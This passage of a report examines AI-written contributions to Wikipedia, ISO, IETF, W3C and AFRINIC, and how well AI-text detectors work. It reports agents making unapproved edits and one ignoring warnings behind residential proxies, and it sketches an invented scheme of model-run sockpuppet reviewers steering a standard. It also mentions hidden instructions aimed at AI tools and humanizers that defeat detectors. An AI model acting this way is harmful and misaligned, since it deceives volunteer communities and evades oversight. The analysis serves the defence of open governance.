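The TomWikiAssist case supports only part of this objection. Volunteers suspected the account before it disclosed anything, and it would have broken the bot rule even if its user page had carried a notice from the first day. Editors also suspected the next account without any disclosure. On 19 March they reported HermeneuticMind, an account that made model-written edits through residential proxies, which disguise traffic as coming from ordinary homes. They blocked it after it ignored their warnings, though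 nobody has confirmed that it was an agent and not a person with a chatbot.

Editors who admit using AI are in a worse position than those who deny it. If style alone cannot justify sanctions, it is hard to punish someone who denies using a model and cites real sources, while an admission supplies the missing evidence. Allowing sanctions based on style alone would remove the advantage of denying it, but it would also punish people who merely write like a chatbot.

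Paid editors who disclose their status on Wikipedia can propose changes on the talk page, but an agent's operator gains no similar option by disclosing. The guideline bars model-written articles whether or not the writer discloses the model, and Wiki Education notes that editors may not use generative AI in talk page discussions either. An operator can apply for bot approval, but volunteers are very unlikely to grant it for writing articles because the policy limits unsupervised work.

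Wiki Education tried a more permissive rule on a small scale, letting flagged text return to Wikipedia if the course instructor, as a subject expert, attested that it was accurate and that they could find each fact in the cited source. Many instructors who tried this found that they could not verify the text. The arrangement worked because each student had an instructor willing to check the text. Wikipedia could offer the same terms to anyone who discloses using a model, but only if the person submitting the draft did the checking, since volunteers do not have the time.

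Undisclosed use has continued since the ban. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported unapproved edits by agents it believed OpenAI had operated, although almost all were tests on pages that general readers do not see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).

Editors can enforce the ban against well-meaning people and careless operators, who together probably account for most of the bad text. That justifies the ban even if some careful users escape it. The ban does much less to stop a firm that is paid to improve a client's article. Such a firm is already breaking the rule on disclosing payment, so breaking a second rule adds little risk. If a model drafts the text and an employee checks every citation, the article will pass the tests that caught the students. Even if every statement is true and properly sourced, the firm may have shortened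 the paragraph about the client's lawsuit.

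## Standards bodies from recruited voters in 2007 to AI-written drafts in 2026

Companies also compete to shape technical standards, because a firm whose design becomes the standard has a head start on everyone who has to copy it. The best-documented attempt to sway a standard by recruiting participants involved Microsoft and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2007, and no AI was used. ISO's members are national standards institutes, and unlike the IETF, it settles contested questions by voting.

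### The OOXML votes

Microsoft wanted ISO to adopt Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format behind Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents. ISO had approved a rival format, OpenDocument, in 2006, and some governments were starting to prefer formats that no single company controlled. Ecma International, an industry standards group, adopted OOXML that December and submitted it to ISO under a fast-track procedure. National institutes had five months to judge the roughly 6,000-page specification.

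Each country had one vote. Its standards institute usually decided how to vote through a committee of interested companies and organisations, which firms in many countries could join by paying a fee. Microsoft could not vote for a country, but its business partners could join the committees that decided how countries voted.

More than twenty companies, most of them Microsoft partners, joined Sweden's committee on OOXML shortly before it met on 27 August 2007. The committee approved OOXML by 25 votes to 6, with three abstentions. It then emerged that an employee of Microsoft's Swedish subsidiary had written to partners urging them to join and offering marketing support in return. Microsoft called the message a mistake and said it had withdrawn the offer. The Swedish institute annulled the vote three days after the meeting because one participant had voted twice. The international ballot closed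 on 2 September, too soon for another meeting, so Sweden abstained.

The institute's rules allowed companies to join late and vote immediately, so the recruiting was not its reason for annulling the vote. The newcomers were real companies under their own names, and anyone could look up their ties to Microsoft, but other committee members could not see that someone had offered a reward for joining.

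OOXML failed in the first international ballot. It needed support from two-thirds of the participating countries that voted, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. It got 53 percent support, with 26 percent against. A yes from Sweden would have raised support only to about 55 percent. Ecma then proposed changes to the text, delegates met in Geneva in February 2008 to discuss them, and countries could revise their votes. OOXML passed with 75 percent of the participating countries in favour and 14 percent of all votes against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed unsuccessfully. Microsoft organised support for OOXML, while IBM, which backed OpenDocument, campaigned hard against it.

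The recruiting also affected other work in the ISO subcommittee responsible for document formats, which several countries had joined as participating members around the time of the OOXML vote. In late 2007, Martin Bryan, who was stepping down as head of one of its working groups, complained that many newcomers then ignored other ballots, so unrelated standards failed for lack of turnout.

The committee that ran the fast track later replaced its own rulebook with the general ISO rules and a supplement. The reform covered how international ballots run, but each national institute still decides who may sit on its own committees, which is where the Swedish recruiting took place.

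### The IETF's argument over AI-written contributions

Recruiting twenty people just to say yes would achieve little under the IETF's rule of rough consensus, because influencing a working group requires technical arguments. Until recently, an engineer had to spend time on each argument.

On 7 February 2026 the network engineer Nick Hilliard started a thread called *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups* on the IETF's general mailing list. In his message, which Kathleen Moriarty (2026) quoted in her reply, he described emails in a couple of his groups that were badly thought through and looked as if someone had pasted them from a chatbot. When others pointed out mistakes, the senders replied with peculiar politeness, either admitting the misunderstanding or denying that there was one. Hilliard was happy for people to use language models to overcome a language barrier. He objected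 that a sender can produce a reply in seconds, while volunteers must work out whether it makes sense, and he expected this to burn people out.

Moriarty knew the problem from teaching. She tells students that she cannot be the first person to read their assignments, because AI text they haven't read usually takes her much longer to assess than it took them to produce.

Job Snijders (2026) described AI-generated drafts followed by AI-generated reviews from different "people" (his quotation marks). He was answering Rob Wilton, who had recently submitted guidelines that AI had mostly written. Wilton had reviewed and improved the text, and had told the people he asked for comments how he produced it. He thought participants who sent rubbish would lose their colleagues' respect, but Snijders replied that there were "zero consequences". Both can be right, because someone like Wilton has a reputation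 to lose, while a newcomer can drop a name and return under another.

### Proposals to require disclosure

Bob Hinden wanted authors to disclose when they had used AI to write an Internet-Draft, a working document that any participant can post and that may eventually become a standard. He did not think the rule should cover emails. John Levine (2026) replied that the people whose drafts suffer most from AI writing "will lie about it". He thought some would not know enough English to understand the rule, and others would have a bad incentive, such as a bonus from their employer for each published document. Levine was not against asking, but he wanted the IETF to be ready for people who ignored the question.

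Brian Carpenter, a former IETF chair, suggested two boxes on the submission form, one for whether the authors had used AI and one for whether they had personally verified its output. He thought authors would feel no shame in ticking an ordinary box. George Michaelson (2026) asked what should happen if someone discovered a false answer late, for example during the authors' final check before publication. Stopping or rejecting the document would need a precise definition of the offence, and probably a way to appeal.

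Christian Huitema (2026) doubted that anyone could define "AI generated". An author might refine a prompt twenty times until the text is right, ask a model to improve a finished draft, work through it with a model paragraph by paragraph, or accept the ends of sentences that software suggests, and Huitema asked which of these counted. He wanted rules about the underlying worries, copyright and plagiarism. Carpenter (2026) answered that the IETF could reasonably demand only a yes or no. He compared it to a patent disclosure, which gives readers a fact and lets them decide whether it matters. For emails, he suggested a short note that AI had contributed.

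A single disclosure box for both grammar checks and wholly machine-written protocols would be of little use to readers, because almost everyone would soon tick it. Carpenter's later proposal, *Guidelines for Ethics of RFC Authorship* (2026), avoids this. Authors would have to disclose, usually in the acknowledgements, when AI created a substantial part of a document, but not when they used it to correct grammar or translate. They would be responsible for everything AI produced. These rules would be only a default for RFCs, the IETF's published documents, and the bodies that approve RFCs could set their own. The guidelines would not apply to emails.

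Levine's objection still applies because this rule has the same weakness as Wikipedia's rule on paid editing: authors with the most to hide lose the most by disclosing. The rule would work better if a false statement had a known penalty, but nobody had settled on one. In June Levine repeated that asking for disclosure was fine, but that requiring it would take far more work than he thought worthwhile for now. In the same exchange, Brian Carpenter (2026) posted a chatbot's summary of research on whether readers want disclosure, placing it below his signature and labeling it as AI content.

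### The draft by a sceptic and a user

*Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) grew out of a disagreement on an IETF mailing list. Chong Feng, whose first language is not English, had used AI to express ideas he had worked out himself, and Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin had recognised the style and stopped reading. Their joint draft presents both sides and explores the problem without proposing a standard. Farrell does not expect it to become an RFC.

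Farrell lists signs that a model wrote a message, including excessive praise for the previous message, geometric words such as "seam", and very long blocks of text. He finds it more disturbing that these senders rarely ask what somebody meant. He suspects that a model picks the most likely reading of an earlier message and then treats it as settled. He argues that a reader who cannot tell whether the named sender is taking part has little reason to reply and may as well treat the message as spam. He adds that this holds even when the sender is known to be a real person, so the problem is different from sockpuppets.

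Feng describes using an AI assistant to scan the mailing lists for relevant threads, then reading the original messages himself. He decides what he thinks, sometimes asking the assistant for the best counter-argument. The assistant then drafts his reply in English, and he revises the draft until it matches what he meant, often removing its hedging between positions. He sends every message himself. This is a clear example of an AI-assisted contribution. Feng justifies the division of labour by arguing that AI systems cannot originate ideas, a claim that has become less plausible. His routine does not depend on that claim, since he could let a model suggest an idea and still take responsibility for deciding whether it is right.

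Farrell and Feng tentatively advise senders to form a position before using AI, check that the result still expresses it, and be open about the process. They suggest that readers who suspect AI use can ask about it on the list, without accusing anyone. They are more certain that the IETF needs guidelines, because confidence in email discussion "may evaporate" without them. They disagree with each other about whether it would be good or bad if people could no longer recognise AI-assisted messages.

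The draft also records others' responses. Some thought a ban could not work. One participant predicted that declarations would become like cookie banners, which appear so often that nobody reads them. Another suggested publishing advice that people could give to their AI agents, such as putting the conclusion first and checking facts before posting. Farrell and Feng themselves warn that someone could hide instructions in a part of an email that human readers don't see, to manipulate other participants' AI tools.

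None of these proposals had become an IETF rule by late August 2026, and there is no published sign that one has since. *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a blog post from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, described the debate that month as still under way. According to the post, opinion had moved within two years from a strong presumption against AI text to resignation, and then to suggestions that careful use might help. In February, Carpenter had also asked for a line about AI in the Note Well, the notice of the policies that every IETF participant agrees to follow. The steering group had approved a new version of the notice only months earlier (Danyliw, 2025, *New IETF Note Well*).

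The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages, had similar complaints that month. Filip Kolarik (2026) wrote that model-written replies were flooding its list on digital credentials. A colleague, Manu Sporny, warned that such posts were "being tolerated for now" but might damage the senders' standing. In March, W3C published a note on using language models in standards work, which Farrell and Feng considered nearly as tentative as their own draft.

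### The AFRINIC dispute

The fullest record of a suspected AI campaign in a technical body comes from AFRINIC, which allocates internet addresses in Africa. Its community makes policy on an open mailing list and at public meetings, and two co-chairs judge whether there is rough consensus.

The dispute concerned a little-known safety measure for internet routing. Each large network on the internet has a number, and an AS-SET is a named list of such networks that internet providers use to decide which routes to accept. Two registries can hold different lists with the same name, and a provider that consults the wrong one may build an incorrect or empty filter. James Bensley of the network company Inter.link proposed starting every new name with the number of the network responsible for it, as in AS64500:AS-CUSTOMERS. The co-chairs found rough consensus at a meeting in Nairobi on 24 June 2026.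 On 16 July they opened the last call, a final period for raising problems that the discussion had missed.

AFRINIC's *Ratification Report for the Policy Proposal, Hierarchical Names for New AS-SETs* (2026) counts 101 posts from 19 objectors by the end of July. Between 17 and 20 July, 14 of them made the same argument, that the proposal would take the registry beyond its narrow role of keeping records. On 19 July, Mark Elkins called for AI agents to be removed from the list. After rereading the objections, Noah (2026), in *AI usage in RPD*, agreed that he and others might be arguing with bots. By the next day, list members were debating a request to pause AI-generated posts.

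One objector, Gugu Dhlamini (2026), openly defended using AI to draft messages, writing that she paid for the tool, chose when to use it and remained responsible for every message. She accepted that moderators could act against spam, impersonation and flooding, but argued that policing writing tools would let familiar participants turn their own preferences into "an unwritten permission system". Nonhlanhla (2026) added that no individual participant had a mandate to silence others.

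Mike Burns, who works in the internet address trade and took no position on the proposal, made the most general case for open participation. He thought moderators should stop anyone who swamped the list, with or without AI, and that everyone else should judge posts by their arguments, whether a person or an AI wrote them. In a later message, Burns (2026) said he would give AI participants "a seat at the table". Noah replied that he had seen the same argument many times, and accused individuals of using several email addresses. A participant who signed as Ben (2026) suggested a compromise in which identifiable people could use AI to help them write, but only humans could join the list.

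Burns's position, like Herz's view of rulemaking, holds for points that a reader can test. But the argument about the registry's role concerns what the people who depend on AFRINIC want from it. Objections from 14 addresses would be some evidence of that if they came from 14 independent people, but almost none if one person sent them all.

The co-chairs decided the matter without establishing who the objectors were. On 21 July, Haitham El-Nakhal (2026) sent *PDWG Co-Chairs communication regarding observed behavior*, which did not mention AI. He reminded everyone that the number of opponents did not count, asked objectors to explain what was new in their arguments and to say whether they spoke for an employer, and threatened unspecified measures against people who kept posting duplicates.

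From 23 July the objections became more specific. The co-chairs' report lists seven new ones, raised by six people. One asked what happens to a name when the network number at its front passes to a new holder, and another pointed out that a correctly named list could still contain an ambiguously named one. The co-chairs answered each in a sentence or two, usually saying that it was outside the proposal's scope or a matter for existing procedures. People who had been told that repetition was useless came back with technical points, and the chairs had to assess every one, a difficulty that Resnick's hundred silent recruits never posed. Diligent objectors would have done the same, so the change does not show that AI was involved.

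According to the report, 63 messages were part of a side discussion about whether the objections were AI-generated or coordinated, and this discussion did not affect the assessment, which rested on the substance of the arguments. Omo Oaiya, of the West and Central African research network WACREN, saw "clear evidence of coordinated submissions" but wanted moderators to act on conduct, whatever tool was used (Oaiya's message of 24 July 2026). One of the objectors, Nonjabulo Sphilile (2026), agreed that excessive posting was harmful whoever wrote the messages. Only the AI-assisted drafting is established, because Dhlamini admitted it, while the bots, the multiple addresses and any sponsor remain allegations.

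According to Bensley's *Require newly created AS-SETs to have hierarchical names* (2026), AFRINIC's board ratified the policy on 25 September. Ignoring head counts therefore protected the decision, though it took a considerable amount of volunteers' time.

### What IETF rules reveal and leave hidden

El-Nakhal asked people to say whether they speak for an employer. The IETF, where everyone formally takes part as an individual, has no general equivalent of this request.

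| Rule or practice | What other participants learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Individual participation | A name and an email address | Employer, client, and whether a person wrote the message |
| Front page of a document | The authors' stated employers | Who pays the people who reviewed it |
| Patent disclosure | Relevant patents that a contributor knows an employer or sponsor holds | Other commercial interests, and patents the contributor does not know about |
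| Draft moderation policy | Suspensions of more than 14 days | Anything a polite account conceals |

The patent rule comes closest to exposing a hidden client. It covers patents held by a contributor's employer or sponsor, so a consultant who promotes a client's patented method must disclose the patent. But contributors must disclose only patents they personally know about, so a client can avoid disclosure by not telling the consultant about its patents. The rule also requires no disclosure when a firm profits from a standard without owning a patent on it.

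IETF participants handle affiliation by custom. Many engineers post from private addresses, as Carpenter, Levine and Snijders did in the February thread, so a private address is no reason for suspicion. In *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, a talk at the IETF's July 2026 meeting in Vienna, Nottingham warns against treating an email domain as an affiliation or an engineer's view as the company's. The custom of separating engineers' views from their employers' lets people say what they think. But the IETF does treat shared employers as a risk when choosing its leaders, and no more than two of the ten voting members of its nominating committee may have the same main affiliation.

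Eggert and Lear propose that the steering group appoint a team of at least five moderators to deal with behaviour across all the IETF's lists. They note that the older procedure for working groups assumes a disruptive person is misguided and can be reasoned with, which poorly describes a paid operator or a program. There was no agreed answer when Nottingham asked whether telling a model to argue a point on a list by itself counts as disruption, or whether it is harassment to announce that you are ignoring someone because you think they are a machine.

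### A scenario with several reviewers

The following scenario is invented. A router manufacturer wants an IETF working group to adopt a method of signalling congestion that its own chips already support. It hires a consultancy, which pays a real freelance engineer to post the draft and uses a language model to run five other accounts. The consultancy presents these as a network manager at a small internet provider, a doctoral student and three software developers. For four months, the five accounts post short, correct comments on other drafts.

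The consultancy gives the model the group's archives. Nottingham has released a tool that lets participants search such records, and one of his example questions asks what objections a proposal is likely to meet. The model predicts two objections. The "student" raises the weaker one, the freelancer changes a paragraph in response, and the "student" says she is satisfied. The "network manager" reports that a trial went smoothly. When the chair looks for open issues, the archive contains a resolved objection, some careful reviews and a report of a successful trial. Nobody has flooded the list or asked for a show of support.

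The scheme works best in a group where few others are paying attention, because any real member can raise the stronger objection and the five accounts cannot outvote it. The trial report is the weakest point, because the chair can ask for the data or for a second network to repeat the test. Farrell and Feng record a suggestion that meetings, in person or by video, and the IETF's slow pace help expose people who rely on AI. Meetings probably would help expose the five accounts, but the slow pace may not. Feng is building an assistant that remembers its user's past positions and style so that his messages sound more like him, and similar software could keep five invented engineers consistent for years.

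The same accounts could also obstruct a competitor's draft, which would be easier. Each reviewer would raise a plausible objection that the draft's authors had to answer, and the manufacturer would gain from every month of delay. A firm could do either with human contractors, as the Swedish recruiting shows, but it would have to find people who understood congestion control and trust all of them to keep quiet.

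No published case confirms that a hidden AI participant has changed a standard. Snijders did not establish that one operator was behind the reviews he saw, and Nottingham said only that some bots "appear to be participating". That is weak evidence that no such case has occurred, because a successful scheme would look like ordinary agreement in the archive. The objections at AFRINIC did attract suspicion, and the board adopted the policy despite them.

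## What detection methods can establish

At AFRINIC, the objectors drew suspicion because 14 of them made the same argument within four days, in prose that other participants thought a machine had written. Similar arguments, similar wording and machine-like prose are separate kinds of evidence. Software can now measure each, but agencies and working group chairs often want to know more than these measurements can show.

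### Matching the wording

The simplest method looks for copied text. To find copies with small changes, a program can cut each comment into overlapping runs of three words, then divide the number of runs two comments share by the total number of distinct runs across the two. For example, the nine-word sentence "This rule will raise heating bills for working families" has seven runs, from "this rule will" to "for working families".

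| Sentence | Shared runs | Different runs in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| This rule will raise heating bills for retired families | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| This rule will not raise heating bills for working families | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Households on modest wages would pay more to stay warm under the proposal | 0 | 18 | 0% |

The measure works better on whole letters. Changing one word in the middle of a 200-word letter alters three of its 198 runs and leaves a score of 97 percent, so a form letter with the sender's town filled in is easy to catch. But the sentence that contradicts the original scores 50 percent, and the one that makes the same point in other words scores zero. A campaign that has a language model write each letter from scratch produces letters that are reworded in the same way.

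In *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) grouped near-identical texts among roughly 51,000 early comments on the White House's research grants proposal. They found 210 form-letter campaigns, which accounted for about 8,400 comments, or 16 percent. Nearly nine in ten of the 2,900 supportive comments came from one campaign. They described the opposition as "overwhelmingly grassroots rather than orchestrated".

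The matching shows that somebody organised the support. It cannot show that the opposition was mostly unorganised, because the ungrouped comments could include many reworded letters. Marcum and Haddad mention that the American Physical Society and the American Geophysical Union gave people online tools to help them write comments. Nothing suggests that those comments were insincere, but comparing their wording would not reveal it if they were.

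The standard advice to agencies would also miss AI-written letters that are worded differently from one another. ACUS recommends posting one example of a set of identical comments, or reporting separately how many there were. GAO suggests that this could ease public fears of AI spam, and it would help readers interpret a docket full of form letters.

### Grouping by argument

A program can also compare comments by meaning. Kao did this in 2017 by averaging the numbers that represented each word in a comment. Newer models convert a whole passage into one list of numbers. They would place the sentence about households on modest wages close to the one about heating bills. They might also place the "will not raise" sentence nearby because it is about the same subject, so a person still has to check which side each comment takes.

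Marcum and Haddad had a language model record each comment's position and concerns, with a second pass to check the labels. About 94 percent of comments opposed the rule. Roughly two-thirds objected that it would politicise grant decisions, and more than half worried that it would harm scientific peer review.

Only 16 percent of the comments shared their wording with others, while two-thirds shared an objection. This pattern would be expected if thousands of scientists had read the proposal for themselves, since its most prominent change was to let political appointees review grants, but one consultant with a language model and a list of names could also produce it. Grouping comments by argument can show that commenters agree, but not whether they reached their views separately.

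The method is more useful for answering comments than for policing them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by the issues they raise and to document how they addressed each objection. That would greatly reduce the work of answering a thousand differently worded letters that make the same point. The main risk is that staff would read only the large groups. A summary of the most common concerns would probably have left out the objection that halted the rule in *Ohio v. EPA*, so staff would still have to read the comments that fit no group.

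The same paper suggests flagging near-duplicate AI comments that a single organisation submits to influence a rule. Grouping similar comments can find the near-duplicates, but the agency would need other evidence that one organisation sent them.

### Programs that recognise AI prose

An AI-text classifier is a program trained on many examples of human and AI writing. It gives each new text a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which to treat the text as AI-written. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged, but raises the false negative rate, which is the share of AI-written texts missed.

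Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four classifiers on 1,992 passages in six genres, including news, novels and consumer reviews, and on matching texts by four language models. They advise institutions to decide how many false accusations they can tolerate before setting the threshold. When false accusations were limited to 0.5 percent, only Pangram, the commercial program that Wiki Education used, still caught AI text reliably. BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, reports in a 2025 summary with the same title that the free alternative wrongly flagged up to 78 percent of human text.

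Researchers have since measured false positives on much larger collections, mostly of texts written before ChatGPT existed. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used English documents from two dozen public datasets, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used old web pages. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used applications to an American master's programme, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used scholarly abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on passages by 99 authors (results in The Decoder, *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*).

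| Test | Human-written texts | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 documents | Pangram 0, Gemini 4 Carbon 1 |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | Pangram 2 |
| The Decoder, on Epoch AI's test | 495 passages | Pangram 0, GPTZero 0, Originality.ai 19 |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | Pangram 0, GPTZero 0 |
| Isley and colleagues | Essays from 2021 | Pangram 0.1%, GPTZero 0.1% |

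Finding no errors in 306 abstracts is compatible with a true error rate of almost 1 percent, whereas finding none in 9,687 documents rules out a rate much above 0.03 percent. One of Desai's co-authors works for Pangram, but tests by other researchers gave similar results. Pangram itself estimates a rate of about one in 10,000 in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, and these results make that believable for ordinary English prose.

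Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's general-purpose models, who had written each text. It caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram, a specialised detector. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol performed about as well and cost $27 per 1,000 documents at list prices, compared with $376 for Pangram. An agency such as the IRS could use GPT-6.1 Sol to screen 20,000 comments averaging 750 words for about $540.

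Experienced readers detect AI writing less accurately than this software but more accurately than Weiss's paid strangers, who did no better than chance. Isley and colleagues showed five admissions officers up to 100 essays each. Given one AI-written essay and one human-written essay, the officers would have rated the AI-written one more suspicious about 70 percent of the time.

### Short, edited and disguised text

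Many public comments are only a few sentences long, which gives a classifier little text to analyze. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram kept most of its accuracy on passages of under 50 words, but the other programs became unreliable.

A detector's result can also depend on which passage is tested. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026), the essayist Freddie deBoer describes being accused of using AI because Pangram labelled a 300-word section of an old essay as entirely AI-written. When he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram labelled it as entirely human-written, including the disputed section. DeBoer says he never uses AI to write. One essay cannot show how common such contradictions are, but anyone who wants to discredit an opponent can test passages until one is labelled AI-written.

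Lists and citations can also cause false positives. After finding that Pangram wrongly flagged some students' bibliographies and outlines, Wiki Education began extracting the ordinary prose before checking it. An agency would need to do the same with standards documents and trade association comments, which are full of section numbers, headings and references.

Text that a person wrote and a model edited is harder to classify, because people disagree about the correct label. Karr and colleagues had a language model improve the prose of published abstracts without giving it any new information. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80 percent of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. The prompt allowed substantial rewriting, so the test does not show how often the detectors flag text when a model only corrects the grammar. But the ideas in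 every abstract came from its human authors, so the results are AI-assisted contributions. Pangram may correctly detect that a model chose many of the words in a comment edited this way, but an agency would still be wrong to treat the comment as fake.

Someone who wants to deceive can also use a "humanizer", software that rewords AI text to evade classifiers. When Karr and colleagues ran their AI rewrites through one called Undetectable AI, Pangram and GPTZero each flagged fewer than 4 percent. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust to a different humanizer, StealthGPT. The studies used different products and different versions of Pangram, so a classifier's resistance to one humanizer is weak evidence of its resistance to another. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the reworded abstracts still made sense, as a campaign's letters would need to in order to persuade. *Evaluating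 the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports an older test in which the three best programs scored 81 to 84 percent after ordinary paraphrasing but only 52 to 71 percent after humanizing. In Epoch AI's test, classifiers also caught fewer AI texts when the model had imitated a particular author's style.

Karr and colleagues conclude that an honest person who uses AI to edit is more likely to be punished than a cheat who uses a humanizer. This follows from their figures if the institution punishes people based on a flag alone.

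Earlier research found that classifiers mistook some writing by people using a second language for AI text. However, when Isley and colleagues tested essays from before ChatGPT, they found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had to take an English test. These applicants wrote well enough to apply to a competitive programme, so the finding may not extend to everyone who writes to a regulator. A fisherman who has a model translate his objections from Portuguese is a different case, because the model did write the English.

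Classifiers are also weaker in languages other than English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram detected about 71 percent of AI text in those languages, and a freely available classifier detected 36 percent.

### How many flags are right

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common AI-written comments are as well as on the program, as it does with software that detects sockpuppets. Suppose an agency screens 20,000 comments with a program that catches 90 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written ones. If 200 of the comments are AI-written, the program would correctly flag about 180 and wrongly flag about 198, so about 48 percent of its flags would be correct. If 2,000 are AI-written, it would correctly flag about 1,800 and wrongly flag about 180, and about 91 percent would be correct.

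| | If 10% are AI-written | If 1% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written comments | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,800 | 180 |
| Human-written comments | 18,000 | 19,800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 180 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1,800 of 1,980 (91%) | 180 of 378 (48%) |

The program is equally accurate in both columns. But AI-written comments are so rare in the second that, although the program wrongly flags only a small percentage of human writers, the agency would accuse more innocent people than guilty ones.

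A program that wrongly flagged only one human text in 10,000 would make about two mistakes in the second column, and 99 percent of its flags would be right. The best classifiers now come close to that on plain English prose. But a false positive rate of 1 percent is realistic for a weaker program or a looser definition of AI-written text. Pangram sometimes labels a text "mixed" instead of AI-written. When Isley and colleagues counted those labels as flags too, the false positive rate on the 2021 essays rose from 0.1 to 1.6 percent.

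The chance of a false flag also rises when an institution checks the same person repeatedly. Each applicant had submitted five essays, and 7.2 percent of the 2021 applicants had at least one that Pangram labelled AI-written or mixed. An IETF participant may post a hundred messages a year. If the program wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written messages, and its errors were independent, an engineer who never used AI would have a 63 percent chance of at least one flag that year.

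Flags on AI-edited comments can outnumber all these errors. Suppose that a model wrote 200 of the 20,000 comments from scratch and another 2,000 people had a chatbot rewrite letters they had composed themselves. A classifier with Pangram's best published rates for false positives and for detecting fully AI-written text might flag 194 of the 200, about two unedited letters, and, at Karr and colleagues' lower rate, 1,280 of the rewritten ones. Only 13 percent of its flags would be on fully AI-written comments. Nearly every flag would correctly identify AI-generated prose, but most of the flagged comments would express a real person's opinion.

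### Whose ideas, and whose name

Some programs now try to classify the source of a text's ideas separately from the source of its prose. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could identify who had decided what a text should say, as well as who had worded it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the ideas in 97 percent of cases, averaged over four combinations of human and AI prose and ideas. It was the only model that reliably recognised AI ideas in a person's own words, doing so in 98 percent of cases, while the others did so in 30 to 80 percent.

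This is closer to the distinction that matters for the fisherman and the nurse. But the sample appears to have included only about 50 texts with AI ideas in human prose, all of them stories. Public comments are also a harder case, because someone who copies an advocacy group's talking points is using human ideas that are not their own. A program that labels those ideas "human" would be correct, but the label wouldn't help the agency.

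Models can sometimes go further and name the writer. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. It named the account behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments. Success depended on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, named the writer of fewer than 2 percent of texts by people it reported not knowing.

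This method therefore cannot identify someone who writes to a regulator only once, or help an agency check whether that person wrote the letter. It might reveal that a new mailing list account belongs to a well-known participant, but it would just as readily expose honest people, including Wikipedia editors who use pseudonyms for their safety.

Identifying which company's model wrote a text is easier but less useful here. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 percent of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But as with Wikipedia accounts, even if one company's model wrote five reviews of an Internet-Draft, that would not show that one person was behind them.

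### Estimating AI use across a whole collection

An agency can estimate how much of its docket is AI-written without relying on any single flag. In the second column of the table above, the program flagged 378 of 20,000 comments, or 1.89 percent. The agency knows that the program flags 1 percent of human texts and 90 percent of AI texts. It can subtract the 1 percent it would expect if nobody had used AI, then divide the remaining 0.89 points by the 89-point difference between the two rates. The result is 1 percent, the true share, even though most of the flags were wrong.

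Other researchers skip the flags and count words directly. Language models use some words much more often than people do, so the frequencies in a mixed collection lie between the human and the AI frequencies:

frequency in the collection = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

Here α (alpha) is the share of the text written by AI. Suppose that a word such as "underscores" appears in 2 of every 1,000 human-written sentences and 22 of every 1,000 AI-written ones. If it appears in 5 of every 1,000 sentences in a docket, then α is 15 percent, because 0.85 × 2 plus 0.15 × 22 equals 5. One word gives an unreliable estimate, so researchers use many and find the α that best fits them all. They take the human frequencies from texts written before ChatGPT and the AI frequencies from texts they generate with a model.

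*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to several kinds of public and business writing.

| Texts | Estimate before ChatGPT | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 1.5% | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Company press releases on Newswire | 2–3% | 23.8% (September 2024) |
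| Company press releases on PRNewswire | 2–3% | 16.5% (September 2024) |
| LinkedIn job postings by small firms | 0–2% | 5–10% (October 2023) |
| United Nations press releases | 2.5% | 13.7% (third quarter of 2024) |

The complaints are the most similar to public comments, since they are letters from individuals to a federal agency. The true figures before ChatGPT should be about zero, so the middle column shows the method's error. Liang and colleagues also tested the method on mixtures with known shares of AI text. When 10 percent of the complaints were AI-written, it estimated 12.2 percent, and its estimates for press releases and complaints were usually two or three percentage points too high. But the method misses AI text that someone has edited heavily, so they present their results as a lower bound. Nobody knows whether this undercount is larger than the overestimate.

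Alpha is a share of sentences, so an alpha of 18 percent could mean that 18 percent of complainants had a chatbot write the whole letter, or that every complainant had it write about a fifth. Liang and colleagues estimated 29.2 percent for Arkansas from 7,376 complaints, but they could not identify any particular complaint as written by AI. An estimate for a docket therefore could not justify discarding any individual comment.

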